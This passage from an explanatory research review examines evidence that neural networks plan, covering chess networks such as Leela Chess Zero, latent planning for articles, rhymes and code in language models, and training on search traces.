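where Q̂(s, a) is the network's estimate of the chance of winning after move a in position s. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as playing without explicit search. The program does compare all the immediate moves, so it looks one move ahead, but anything further has to come from the network's estimates.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people online. The researchers also held a tournament between chess programs and tested them on 10,000 puzzles, where a program had to find every move of the solution.

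| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network, no search | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.3 percent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data, so the network had learned something general about chess. It was still clearly weaker than Stockfish, the program it copied. Under the standard chess rating formula, the 412-point gap between them means the network would score about 9 percent against Stockfish.

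The network's rating against other programs online was also only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost positions that programs play on, that ratings for people and programs may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

The network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning easily, a weakness especially relevant to planning. Whenever Stockfish had found a forced checkmate, the researchers recorded the chance of winning as 100 percent, whether the mate would take three moves or thirty, so several moves could look equally good. In one game, a smaller version of the network had a checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to checkmate in five.

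That would have been harmless if the network had then carried out the longer mate. But it kept no record of its previous choices, and its estimates, though accurate, didn't specify how to finish the game. It could switch from one winning plan to another on every move, and it occasionally drew or even lost. The researchers had to let Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

### Copying moves and copying evaluations

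Ruoss and colleagues also trained three versions of a smaller network, with 9 million weights, to compare what networks learn from different records of Stockfish's judgments. The first learned to predict only Stockfish's preferred move, which is behavioural cloning. The second learned to evaluate positions, and the third learned to evaluate every legal move.

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Rating advantage, same games | Rating advantage, same number of examples |
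|---|---|---|---|
| The best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |
| The value of each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| The value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |

The same games provide about 30 times as many examples for the network that evaluates every move, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves. When the researchers gave each network 40 million examples, the two networks that used evaluations did about equally well, and both were still rated around 250 points above the network that copied moves.

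Evaluations of all the moves in a position can contain much more information than the best move alone. Naming the best of 30 moves provides at most log₂ 30, or about 5 bits. The researchers sorted estimates into 128 levels, so each estimate provides at most 7 bits, and 30 of them provide at most 210. The true figures are lower because the estimates are partly predictable, but knowing only the best move doesn't show whether another move is nearly as good or a blunder.

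The best move is a small finished plan. Evaluations also include the planner's scores for the moves it rejected, but not the continuations it searched to produce those scores. The network's success when trained on evaluations is therefore only partly evidence about learning from finished plans.

The experiment also doesn't establish how the network computes its estimates. With the same number of weights, networks with 8 or 16 layers solved about 80 percent of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved 55 and 41 percent. The deeper networks might calculate more moves ahead or apply more elaborate heuristics.

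### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internal activity of a network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program modelled on AlphaZero. Leela normally combines a network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers studied the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

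The network learned from a computer planner rather than a human one. An earlier version of Leela played the training games using tree search, which explores promising moves more often than poor ones. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) explains that the network learned to predict the share of the search's visits that went to each move. These shares show how the search rated the moves, but not the continuations it examined. The network also learned to predict who won each game, so its training included some information about outcomes.

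Jenner and colleagues looked for puzzles that probably required look-ahead. They began with 900,000 online puzzles, removed those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the full network got right. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A network that looks ahead should represent the rook's move in some way before it chooses the knight's.

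The researchers tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a piece, that affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing its activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the changed version.

The square where White's follow-up move would land, h4 in the example, was unusually important in the middle layers. Replacing its activity at layer 10 reduced the probability of the correct first move by an average equivalent to a fall from 50 to 13 percent. The most influential of the other squares in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent. This comparison left out the changed square and the square where the first move lands, because both were bound to matter.

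They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the follow-up move's square to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, blocking this one connection reduced the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 percent. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect.

Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, and 22 of them follow knight moves. In longer puzzles, the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the follow-up move's square. This should prevent the network from taking into account what the piece could do from that square. In 60 percent of these puzzles, the probability of the correct move fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 18 percent.

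Finally, a probe identified the square of the follow-up move with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a network with random weights, so it was mostly reading information that Leela had computed. The patching and blocking experiments show that Leela also uses such information to choose the first move. That fits the definition of planning, at least in these puzzles, and supports dxu's suspicion that a network trained to predict a search looks beyond the next move.

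The puzzles were unusual, though. In 83 percent of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17 percent. Jenner and colleagues make no claim about ordinary positions, where heuristics may be enough.

They also studied only one continuation per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several, which internal search would require. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and presents evidence that it considers several sequences of moves. How much it does so varies greatly with the position. This brings Leela closer to meeting the definition of internal search, but the definition also requires the network to choose between the sequences by comparing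 their predicted results.

### When heuristics override look-ahead

A network can find the right plan internally and still not follow it. Sandmann and colleagues examined which move Leela's network would choose if its remaining layers made no further changes. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. They selected puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had and found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

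Look-ahead was working in the forgotten puzzles. Blocking the connection from the follow-up move's square again reduced the probability of the correct move, and a probe could identify the follow-up move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. The network also estimates who will win, and in 97 percent of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was more favorable after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

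The correct move usually led to a sacrifice, while the network tended to prefer a quiet move. The researchers suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most positions. They tested this by altering the network's activity at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, although it failed some puzzles it had solved before.

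When the researchers ran the search from Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1 percent of its visits went to the correct move, so the forgetting did not come from the planner that Leela copied. The network had probably never trained on these positions, and it applied a tendency that suited its usual training games.

The quality of a network's moves is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it plans. Ruoss and colleagues' network produces excellent moves, but there is no evidence yet that it looks ahead internally. Leela sometimes looks ahead correctly and then makes the wrong move.

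### When copying plans produces look-ahead

A network benefits from looking ahead only where the text so far doesn't determine what comes next. In the star, the correct earlier steps determined every step after the first choice, while in the tree the network had to use the goal again at each fork. Human plans contain both kinds of step. In a description of a journey from Leeds to Brighton, the words after "From Leeds, take the" depend on the destination, but those after "At King's Cross, walk across the road to" follow from the route so far.

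The network also needs some examples it can solve with a short look-ahead. Xu and colleagues' models failed when every example required six or more steps. They describe earlier experiments by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. Ye and colleagues' result about training maps that a network can handle also supports this. Human text naturally mixes short and long plans, such as shopping trips and five-year projects.

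Variety makes memorised routes less useful. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that standard transformers are reliable on routes they saw in training but do much worse when they have to combine parts of different routes. Training on the same map with different goals also helps, because the network then can't predict the route from the map alone. Frydenlund tried this on star-shaped maps, with the links of each arm kept in order and the goal given after the map. The share of successful training runs rose from 9 to 91 percent with four arms and from 9 to 36 percent with five.

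But variety alone is not enough. All the maps in the original path-star experiment had different labels, and the networks still learned only to follow links.

Finally, it helps if the examples show how the planner rated the alternatives. Leela learned from how often the search visited each move, and the networks in Ruoss and colleagues' experiments learned chess better from evaluations than from the best moves. The tree network didn't need such detail, but each of its problems had only one correct route, which it could find by working backwards.

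People seldom write down an evaluation of every option they had. Someone describing a trip to Brighton names the train they took and perhaps one they decided against, but they don't estimate the arrival time of every train they could have caught. In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, the general-purpose language model GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5 percent of the chess puzzles, while the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations solved 95.4 percent.

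## Planning inside language models as they write

People often choose a word because of one that comes later. A writer puts "an" before "accountant", and a poet chooses words in the middle of a line to lead to the rhyme. A model that anticipates the later word can predict the earlier one better, so pretraining on human text somewhat favors looking ahead. Researchers have examined a few dozen language models for signs of this. They found latent planning in some of them, usually over a few words, but have not yet found internal search.

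### Why a successful probe isn't enough

Suppose someone gives a language model the first sentence of a children's story and asks for one more sentence that introduces a new animal. If a probe can predict the animal before the model writes anything, the model seems to have a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen ran this experiment with 1,000 stories. In the three models where the probe worked best, it scored about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 at identifying the four most common animals. To check whether the models used this information, they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal, and copied the internal activity at the end of the second prompt into the first, at every layer. If that activity held a plan, the model should have switched to the second animal. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

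A probe can predict the animal even if the model has no plan, because the story affects both the model's activity and its eventual choice. If a story takes place on a farm, a pig is likely to appear, so the probe only has to detect the farm. The words before the animal didn't point to a plan either. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but that description fits many other animals. The experiment can't rule out a plan stored somewhere other than the end of the prompt, but it shows that the probe's success was poor evidence of a plan.

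The same problem affects *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). The researchers asked two models for 60 guesses in a row at the heights of random British adults, and used a probe to predict each guess from the model's activity eight tokens earlier. The predictions improved as the list grew, until they accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's. The researchers interpret this as a plan that becomes stable once the model is mostly reading its own text. But the models always wrote the most probable token, which can produce repetitive lists, and a probe can predict a repetitive list even if the model didn't plan it.

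### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen therefore used interventions to test their two conditions, forward and backward planning. Their main test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of these, 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 percent of the time, so the "an" cases are the informative ones.

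The researchers tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always wrote "a". The models with 4 and 8 billion weights did somewhat better, and only the one with 14 billion got more than 80 percent of the "an" cases right.

To see how it did this, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, extra networks trained to reproduce part of a model's computation using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, and ideally each responds to a single concept. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were already active in the 14-billion-weight model. They activated other features that promote "an", and the model wrote "an accountant".

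Switching off the features for the planned word made the models less likely to write "an" in cases where they had been getting it right. Raising the features to five times their normal strength made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had been getting it wrong. Raising randomly chosen features had no such benefit.

The "accountant" features promote "an" through the "an" features, not only through direct association. The researchers tested this by holding all the other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the "accountant" features now did harm as often as good.

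Hanna and Ameisen used a different task to address the possibility that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, which would involve no planning. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model has to write "is" because the next word will be "1", and it is unlikely to treat "is 1" as a single word. Larger models again had features for the coming number, and these affected the verb. Small models could do the subtraction but could not use the result in advance to choose the verb, so they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog".

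The ability to plan ahead is inconsistent. In Spanish, the article has to match the gender of the noun that follows. None of the models chose the feminine "la" in more than 60 percent of the cases that needed it, and the researchers found few planning features. In Chinese, many nouns need a particular measure word before them. In a test of only ten sentences, swapping the features for the planned noun changed the measure word as expected in about 20 percent of trials with the smallest model and 52 percent with the largest.

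The successful English examples show latent planning over a distance of two words. In the "accountant" example, the model seems to reach the target word by recalling that accountants handle financial records. "Bookkeeper" would also fit, and would have needed "a" instead of "an", but the experiment provides no evidence that the model compared the two.

### Preparing for later words, on purpose or by accident

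*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a network might compute something useful for a later token. In pre-caching, the network computes it because it will help with that later token, even if it does nothing for the next one. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the network computes only what helps with the next token, and the result happens to be useful again later.

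Pretraining can produce pre-caching, in which a model computes information that doesn't help its next prediction but helps later ones. This can happen because later predictions draw on the network's earlier activity, so gradient descent adjusts that activity to improve them too. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary training with myopic training, in which the computation at each token serves only the next prediction. They found that a transformer could learn pre-caching on an artificial dataset. In natural language, especially in smaller models, the results were better explained by breadcrumbs, meaning that the computation useful for the next prediction also helps later ones. Pre-caching became more important as models grew.

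The "accountant" example doesn't require pre-caching. The model needs the noun to predict the next token, "an", so even myopic training could teach it to work out the noun early. The benefit is small, since a model that knew only how often each article occurs in Hanna and Ameisen's descriptions would need about 0.8 bits of information on average to identify the right one, and knowing the noun would save nearly all of that. Human writers chose the article to fit the noun, so learning to predict the article teaches a network to anticipate the noun.

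Rhyming poetry is a better place to look for pre-caching. The first word of a line usually depends very little on the line's last word, so a model that has already worked out the last word when the line begins is probably preparing for words further ahead.

### A rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

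Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" activated features for the rhyme, which activated features for words that fit it.

The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the model could end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. These changes affected the last word only if the researchers made them at the line break.

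The planned word also shaped the middle of the line. As the model chose the word "like", the "rabbit" features were promoting features for comparisons, which lead naturally to "like a starving rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" removed the comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues also added features for "rabbit" and "green" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 percent of cases. After a first line about moonlight, the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In another poem, adding "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the target can be an idea rather than an exact word.

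This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions over a whole line of verse, and it is the clearest example of latent planning in a language model. It is less certain how often this happens, because the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model didn't always plan or their tools missed the features. Artificially adding a word shows that the model can write towards a target, but not how often it sets one itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through further training after learning to imitate text, so the result doesn't show that imitation alone was enough to produce planning.

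### Rhymes in open models

Other researchers can't repeat this experiment on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. They have instead studied models whose weights anyone can download, and their results differ.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines of rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-weight model found a perfect rhyme about 60 percent of the time, but it seemed to do little planning of the second line's ending when it began that line. Near the end of the line, features that signal an approaching line ending became active. These made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it had to match. When the researchers switched these features on early, the larger models produced a rhyme more than two words sooner than usual.

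The researchers also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound. The larger models then rhymed with the new sound about 40 percent of the time, so the features did influence the later word. The replacement also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and kept the replacement features in place, the model was no more likely to complete the altered line with the new rhyme than to complete the original line with it. These models met the first condition but not the second, and their usual method looks more like a heuristic of finding a word with the right sound near the end of a line.

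In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui tested whether probes could identify the upcoming rhyme at the line break in 14 models with up to 70 billion weights. On ordinary text, the probes identified a token eight places ahead no better than guessing from token frequency. They did far better in couplets, where the rhyming word came an average of about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the probes also identified the rhyme more accurately at the line break than at the first word of the new line.

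Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out which models relied on this information. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" or "a sudden sense of fear". They ran each model on the "fright" version and replaced its activity at a single position, in all layers, with its activity from the "fear" version. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the replacement word.

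| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, used rhyme information stored at the line break. The others continued to rely on the rhyme word itself, which agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads moved nearly all of the information to the line break at about layer 30 of 62. The test used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is much too large for the small sample to explain. Model size can't fully explain the gap either, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

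Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more generous conclusion. They tested 23 open models and report planning in all of them, down to models with 1 billion weights. Their method was steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activity. To steer from lines ending in "-ing" sounds towards "-ight", for example, they averaged the activity at the end of many first lines of each kind and added

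$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{ight}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ing}})$$

to the activity at one token. One model had completed a couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested for backward planning by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second line, then asking the model to fill in that word. Given only "Soaring above bathed in a golden", a model will probably write "light", even though it no longer has anything to rhyme with. Every model's completions matched the missing rhyme more often than chance. Lines written while the model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

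One possible reason this looks better than Hanna and Ameisen's result is that steering worked in all the models at the last word of the first line, mostly in the early layers. A change there may simply make the model act as if the first line had ended with a different word, and writing a different second line after the first has been edited isn't evidence of planning.

Second, words that rhyme can share a subject. Many first lines that end in "light", "night" or "bright" are about light and darkness, and so are the lines that follow them. A model can end a line about a golden glow with "light" because the word fits the subject, without having planned the rhyme. Neither point shows that the small models don't plan, but together they weaken the evidence that the models do.

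Steering at the line break avoids the first problem because a line break has no sound. It had a strong effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where the added pattern changed both the rhyme and the words leading to it, much as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the best cases of latent planning over a whole line in open models, and two separate methods support the finding for Gemma3 27B.

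### Planning and improvising in code

Programs also contain words that depend on later ones. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, by Jatin Nainani and colleagues, examines Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on short programming tasks and on the carrot couplet. The researchers counted the model as planning only if suppressing the feature for a later token also changed the next token and at least one in between.

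Gemma-2-2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of planning. The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only immediately before the model wrote the word. Claude 3.5 Haiku already had "habit" available at the line break, so two models can produce the same rhyme in different ways.

Of the 60 programming tasks that the model solved, the method gave a clear result on 24. The model planned on 13 of these and improvised on 11, sometimes switching between the two within a single program. The researchers found no rule that predicted which it would do.

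In one task where the model planned, it had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The easy solution is to sort the digits, so the model began its program with `digits.sort()`. Just before it wrote "digits", a feature for "sort" was active in layer 17 of 26. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with `max_num =` instead, never sorted anything, and failed the task. The model therefore wrote "digits" partly because it was going to write "sort" next, which is latent planning, again over a very short distance.

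Another example is less convincing. Asked to find the n-th tetrahedral number, the model wrote the correct formula, n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The researchers traced the "2" in this formula to a feature at the word "find" in the instructions, and suppressing that feature led to a faulty program. But a language model reads from left to right, and at "find" it hadn't yet reached the words that name the number, so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula. Features at later words might have been. A change early in the prompt can disrupt much of what follows, so a feature can pass the researchers' test without representing a plan.

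### Models that have only been pretrained

Most of these experiments used models that were trained further after pretraining. Base models, which have only been pretrained, give the most useful evidence about what imitating text does on its own.

Hanna and Ameisen gave the base versions of the Qwen-3 models the same tests. The base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", and those with at least 1.7 billion weights got more of the "an" cases right. This skill therefore did not come from later training.

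The order reversed for the choice between "is" and "are". Only the tuned models learned to write "is" reliably, although the base models could work out how many animals were left. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the article task resembles ordinary text, while counting tasks resemble the mathematics that later training emphasises.

This comparison measured only what the base models wrote, whereas Maar and colleagues intervened on models' internal activity. They compared pairs of questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering the model towards "heart" at the question mark made it answer "heart" more often, and also made it write "a" more often before the answer. This worked in all 23 models, including the base models. The strong effects of steering at the line break in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B also appeared in their base versions, so pretraining is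 enough to produce latent planning across a line of verse.

Base models are nevertheless worse at some planning tasks. Nainani and colleagues tested the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the 24 programming tasks for which they had classified the tuned version as planning or improvising. The base model solved all 11 tasks where the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 where the tuned model had planned. If the six failures had been spread at random across the 24 tasks, all six would have been among the planned ones about once in 78 times. The planned tasks may also have been harder in other ways. The tuned model's perfect score means little, because the researchers chose tasks it had already solved.

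The base model failed the digits task because it planned towards "max" instead of "sort", and so never sorted the digits. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the "2" of the correct formula and a minus sign, and it wrote 1 + 2(n − 1). For n = 5, this gives 9, but the right answer is 35. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that later training improves the choice of target but doesn't create the ability to plan towards one.

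Pretraining may also teach planning less strongly than it could. Hanna and Ameisen note that a model in pretraining always receives the correct earlier words, as in the path-star experiments. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives "an" as the next word, and its loss rises slightly on one token. In reward training, the model has to continue from its own "a", so it might face more pressure to plan ahead. They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it.

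Pretraining seems to produce a collection of separate planning abilities. The Qwen-3 models use different mechanisms to choose articles and rhymes, and Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma2 9B contribute little to answering questions. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that a network learns to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to improve, and then in one situation at a time, starting where planning improves its predictions most. The larger models in their study had some features for short phrases, such as "in the night", that adjusted the preceding words to fit. But when the researchers activated these features in unrelated stories, even the 14-billion-weight model produced a coherent, properly adapted phrase only about 10 percent of the time.

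These studies support a modest version of the argument that models can learn to plan by imitating text. Imitation can teach a network to prepare for words it is about to write, but it has not been shown to teach a general procedure that the network could use to plan a train journey as well as a rhyme. However, the models in these studies are small by current standards, and most of the studies found more planning in larger models.

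### Whether models compare alternatives

Internal search requires more than one candidate. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and the base version of Gemma-2-2B had features for two different formulas. In both cases, removing one candidate led the model to use the other, so the candidates were real alternatives.

The model may still have chosen between "rabbit" and "habit" without considering what each would lead to. The carrot in the first line makes "rabbit" more likely, and this association could determine the choice before the model has represented a line ending in either word. Gemma's choice of the wrong formula also suggests it wasn't checking what each formula would produce.

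*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tested more systematically whether networks keep track of alternatives. The researchers trained small transformers to find routes on random maps. Each map had two correct routes from the start to the goal and one decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. The network had to write only one correct route, and the researchers wanted to know whether its activity beforehand also contained information about the other correct route.

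They summarised the network's activity with a limited set of codes, and did the same for the routes. They then measured the mutual information between the two, which is how much one code reveals about the other:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This figure is zero if the codes are unrelated, and 1 bit if there are two equally common codes and each always occurs with the same partner. The researchers divided the figure for the unused correct route by the figure for the decoy, so a ratio above 1 means the network held more information about the correct alternative than about the decoy.

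| Training | Ratio, routes of 4 points | Solved | Ratio, routes of 6 points | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.6 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens | 6.3 | 88% | 1.8 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the networks kept some information about a correct route that they didn't use, though much less on the longer routes. On the short routes, the activity before the answer also contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect from a network that works backwards from the goal.

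Working backwards could also explain the ratios. Only the two correct routes lead to the goal, so a network that traces links back from the goal will find both and miss the decoy. It doesn't need to compare the two, because they are equally long and either is a correct answer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning, and they didn't alter the stored information to see whether the answer changed. They also trained these networks on artificial maps, so the result is little evidence of what models learn from human text.

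None of these experiments worsened the predicted result of one option to see whether the model would switch to another. In the carrot couplet, that would mean lowering an estimate of how well a line ending in "rabbit" would turn out, without changing the "rabbit" features.

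## Deliberation in words: copied search and training by reward

Researchers have not yet found internal search in language models, but many current models compare options in writing at length before they answer. They could have learned this from text that records a search, from training by reward, or from both.

### How writing extends a search

During a forward pass, the last layer's output cannot go back to the first layer. But once the model has written a token, the next pass reads that token at the first layer and can build on it. A model with 80 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run up to 80,000 layers of computation in sequence.

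*State over Tokens* (2025) describes the written tokens as the state of a computation, meaning the information the computation needs to continue. It also warns that a token's role in the computation may differ from its meaning to a reader.

The number game Countdown shows how text can hold a search. The player combines the given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing until only the target is left. Suppose the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. There are six pairs to start with and four operations for each, which makes 24 possible first steps. There are then 12 possible second steps and 4 third steps, or 1,152 sequences in all. A written search might go like this:

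1. 74 − 24 = 50, which leaves 36, 44 and 50.
2. 50 − 44 = 6, which leaves 36 and 6. These can make 42, 30, 216 or 6, but not 18.
3. Go back to 36, 44 and 50. 44 − 36 = 8, which leaves 50 and 8. These can make 58, 42, 400 or 6.25.
4. Go back to the start. 74 + 24 = 98, which leaves 36, 44 and 98.
5. 36 + 44 = 80, which leaves 98 and 80. 98 − 80 = 18.

The first step was a dead end, since no way of combining 36, 44 and 50 gives 18. The finished plan has only three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18. It gives no reason for starting with 74 + 24. The search trace shows which starts failed and keeps the original numbers and failed branches available for later passes.

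### Training on search traces

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more from traces like this than from finished plans. They trained two transformers from random weights on 500,000 Countdown puzzles. One learned from correct solutions with no wrong turns, and the other from traces of simple search programs that used 12 strategies. Only 57 percent of the traces reached the target, so the second model saw far fewer correct solutions.

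It nevertheless solved 51 percent of new puzzles despite making about two arithmetic mistakes per puzzle, while the model trained only on solutions solved 26 percent. It also didn't follow any one of the 12 strategies closely, so it had learned something more general than a single program's strategy.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, made a similar comparison with mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Their traces came from A-star, a standard search algorithm. At each moment, A-star looks next at the position n with the lowest value of

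$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g(n) is the number of steps taken to reach n and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. If a square is 3 steps from the start, and the goal is 4 columns and 2 rows away from it, f is 3 + 6 = 9. The trace lists every square that A-star considers, together with these numbers, and ends with the best route.

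On mazes, even the smallest model trained on traces beat much larger models trained only on routes, especially when there were few training examples. The gap was modest on Sokoban. The models trained on traces reproduced them without error for more than 90 percent of the test mazes, even though the traces were thousands of tokens long.

| Training text | Weights | Puzzles solved | Solved with an optimal plan |
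|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Traces and solutions | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Traces and solutions | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

Lehnert and colleagues attribute the advantage to extra computation, because a model that writes out a search can do more work on a harder puzzle. A trace may also be easier to learn from, since each token follows from the text so far by a short calculation, whereas the first move of a solution may depend on everything that comes later. The path-star task was hard for the same reason, and models learned it quickly once they wrote out the backward steps.

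Both groups then went beyond copying by training a model on its own successful searches. Lehnert and colleagues had their smallest Sokoban model write 32 searches for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the model on the searches they kept. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, needed 26.8 percent fewer search steps than A-star and found optimal plans for 93.7 percent of the test puzzles. The Countdown models also improved with this kind of training. They solved about 36 percent of a set of puzzles that the search programs had failed to solve when producing the traces, and about 4 percent of those that none of the programs could solve. Both methods apply outcome selection to a search that the model first learned by imitation.

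### Traces from the wrong maze

The improvement could come from the example of searching that a trace gives the model, or from the large amount of extra text the model writes before answering. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by training a model on traces that had nothing to do with the problem.

The researchers trained transformers with about 380 million weights from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. One model learned only the routes. Another learned to write the A-star trace for each maze and then the route. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with another maze's trace, followed by the correct route for the maze shown. In testing, any route that reached the goal without crossing a wall counted as correct.

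| Training text | Mazes of the training type | Mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct traces and routes | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled traces and routes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The shuffled traces worked about as well as the correct ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with training mazes that could contain loops, the model trained on shuffled traces solved 89.1 percent of mazes, compared with 56.2 percent for the model trained on correct traces.

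A model can therefore benefit from training on search traces without learning to search in writing. The third model's traces were never valid searches of its own maze, so it must have found the route some other way. It may have worked out the route internally during the extra forward passes, as the tree network described earlier used commas to store pieces of a route. Valmeekam and colleagues offer another possibility, that the extra text acts as an addition to the prompt and brings the maze closer to what the model learned in training.

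This weakens the evidence from Lehnert and colleagues' models, which also wrote a search before the answer. It matters less for the first Countdown experiment, where the solution has to appear as a branch of the written search. A model that wrote out the search for a different puzzle would therefore almost never reach the target.

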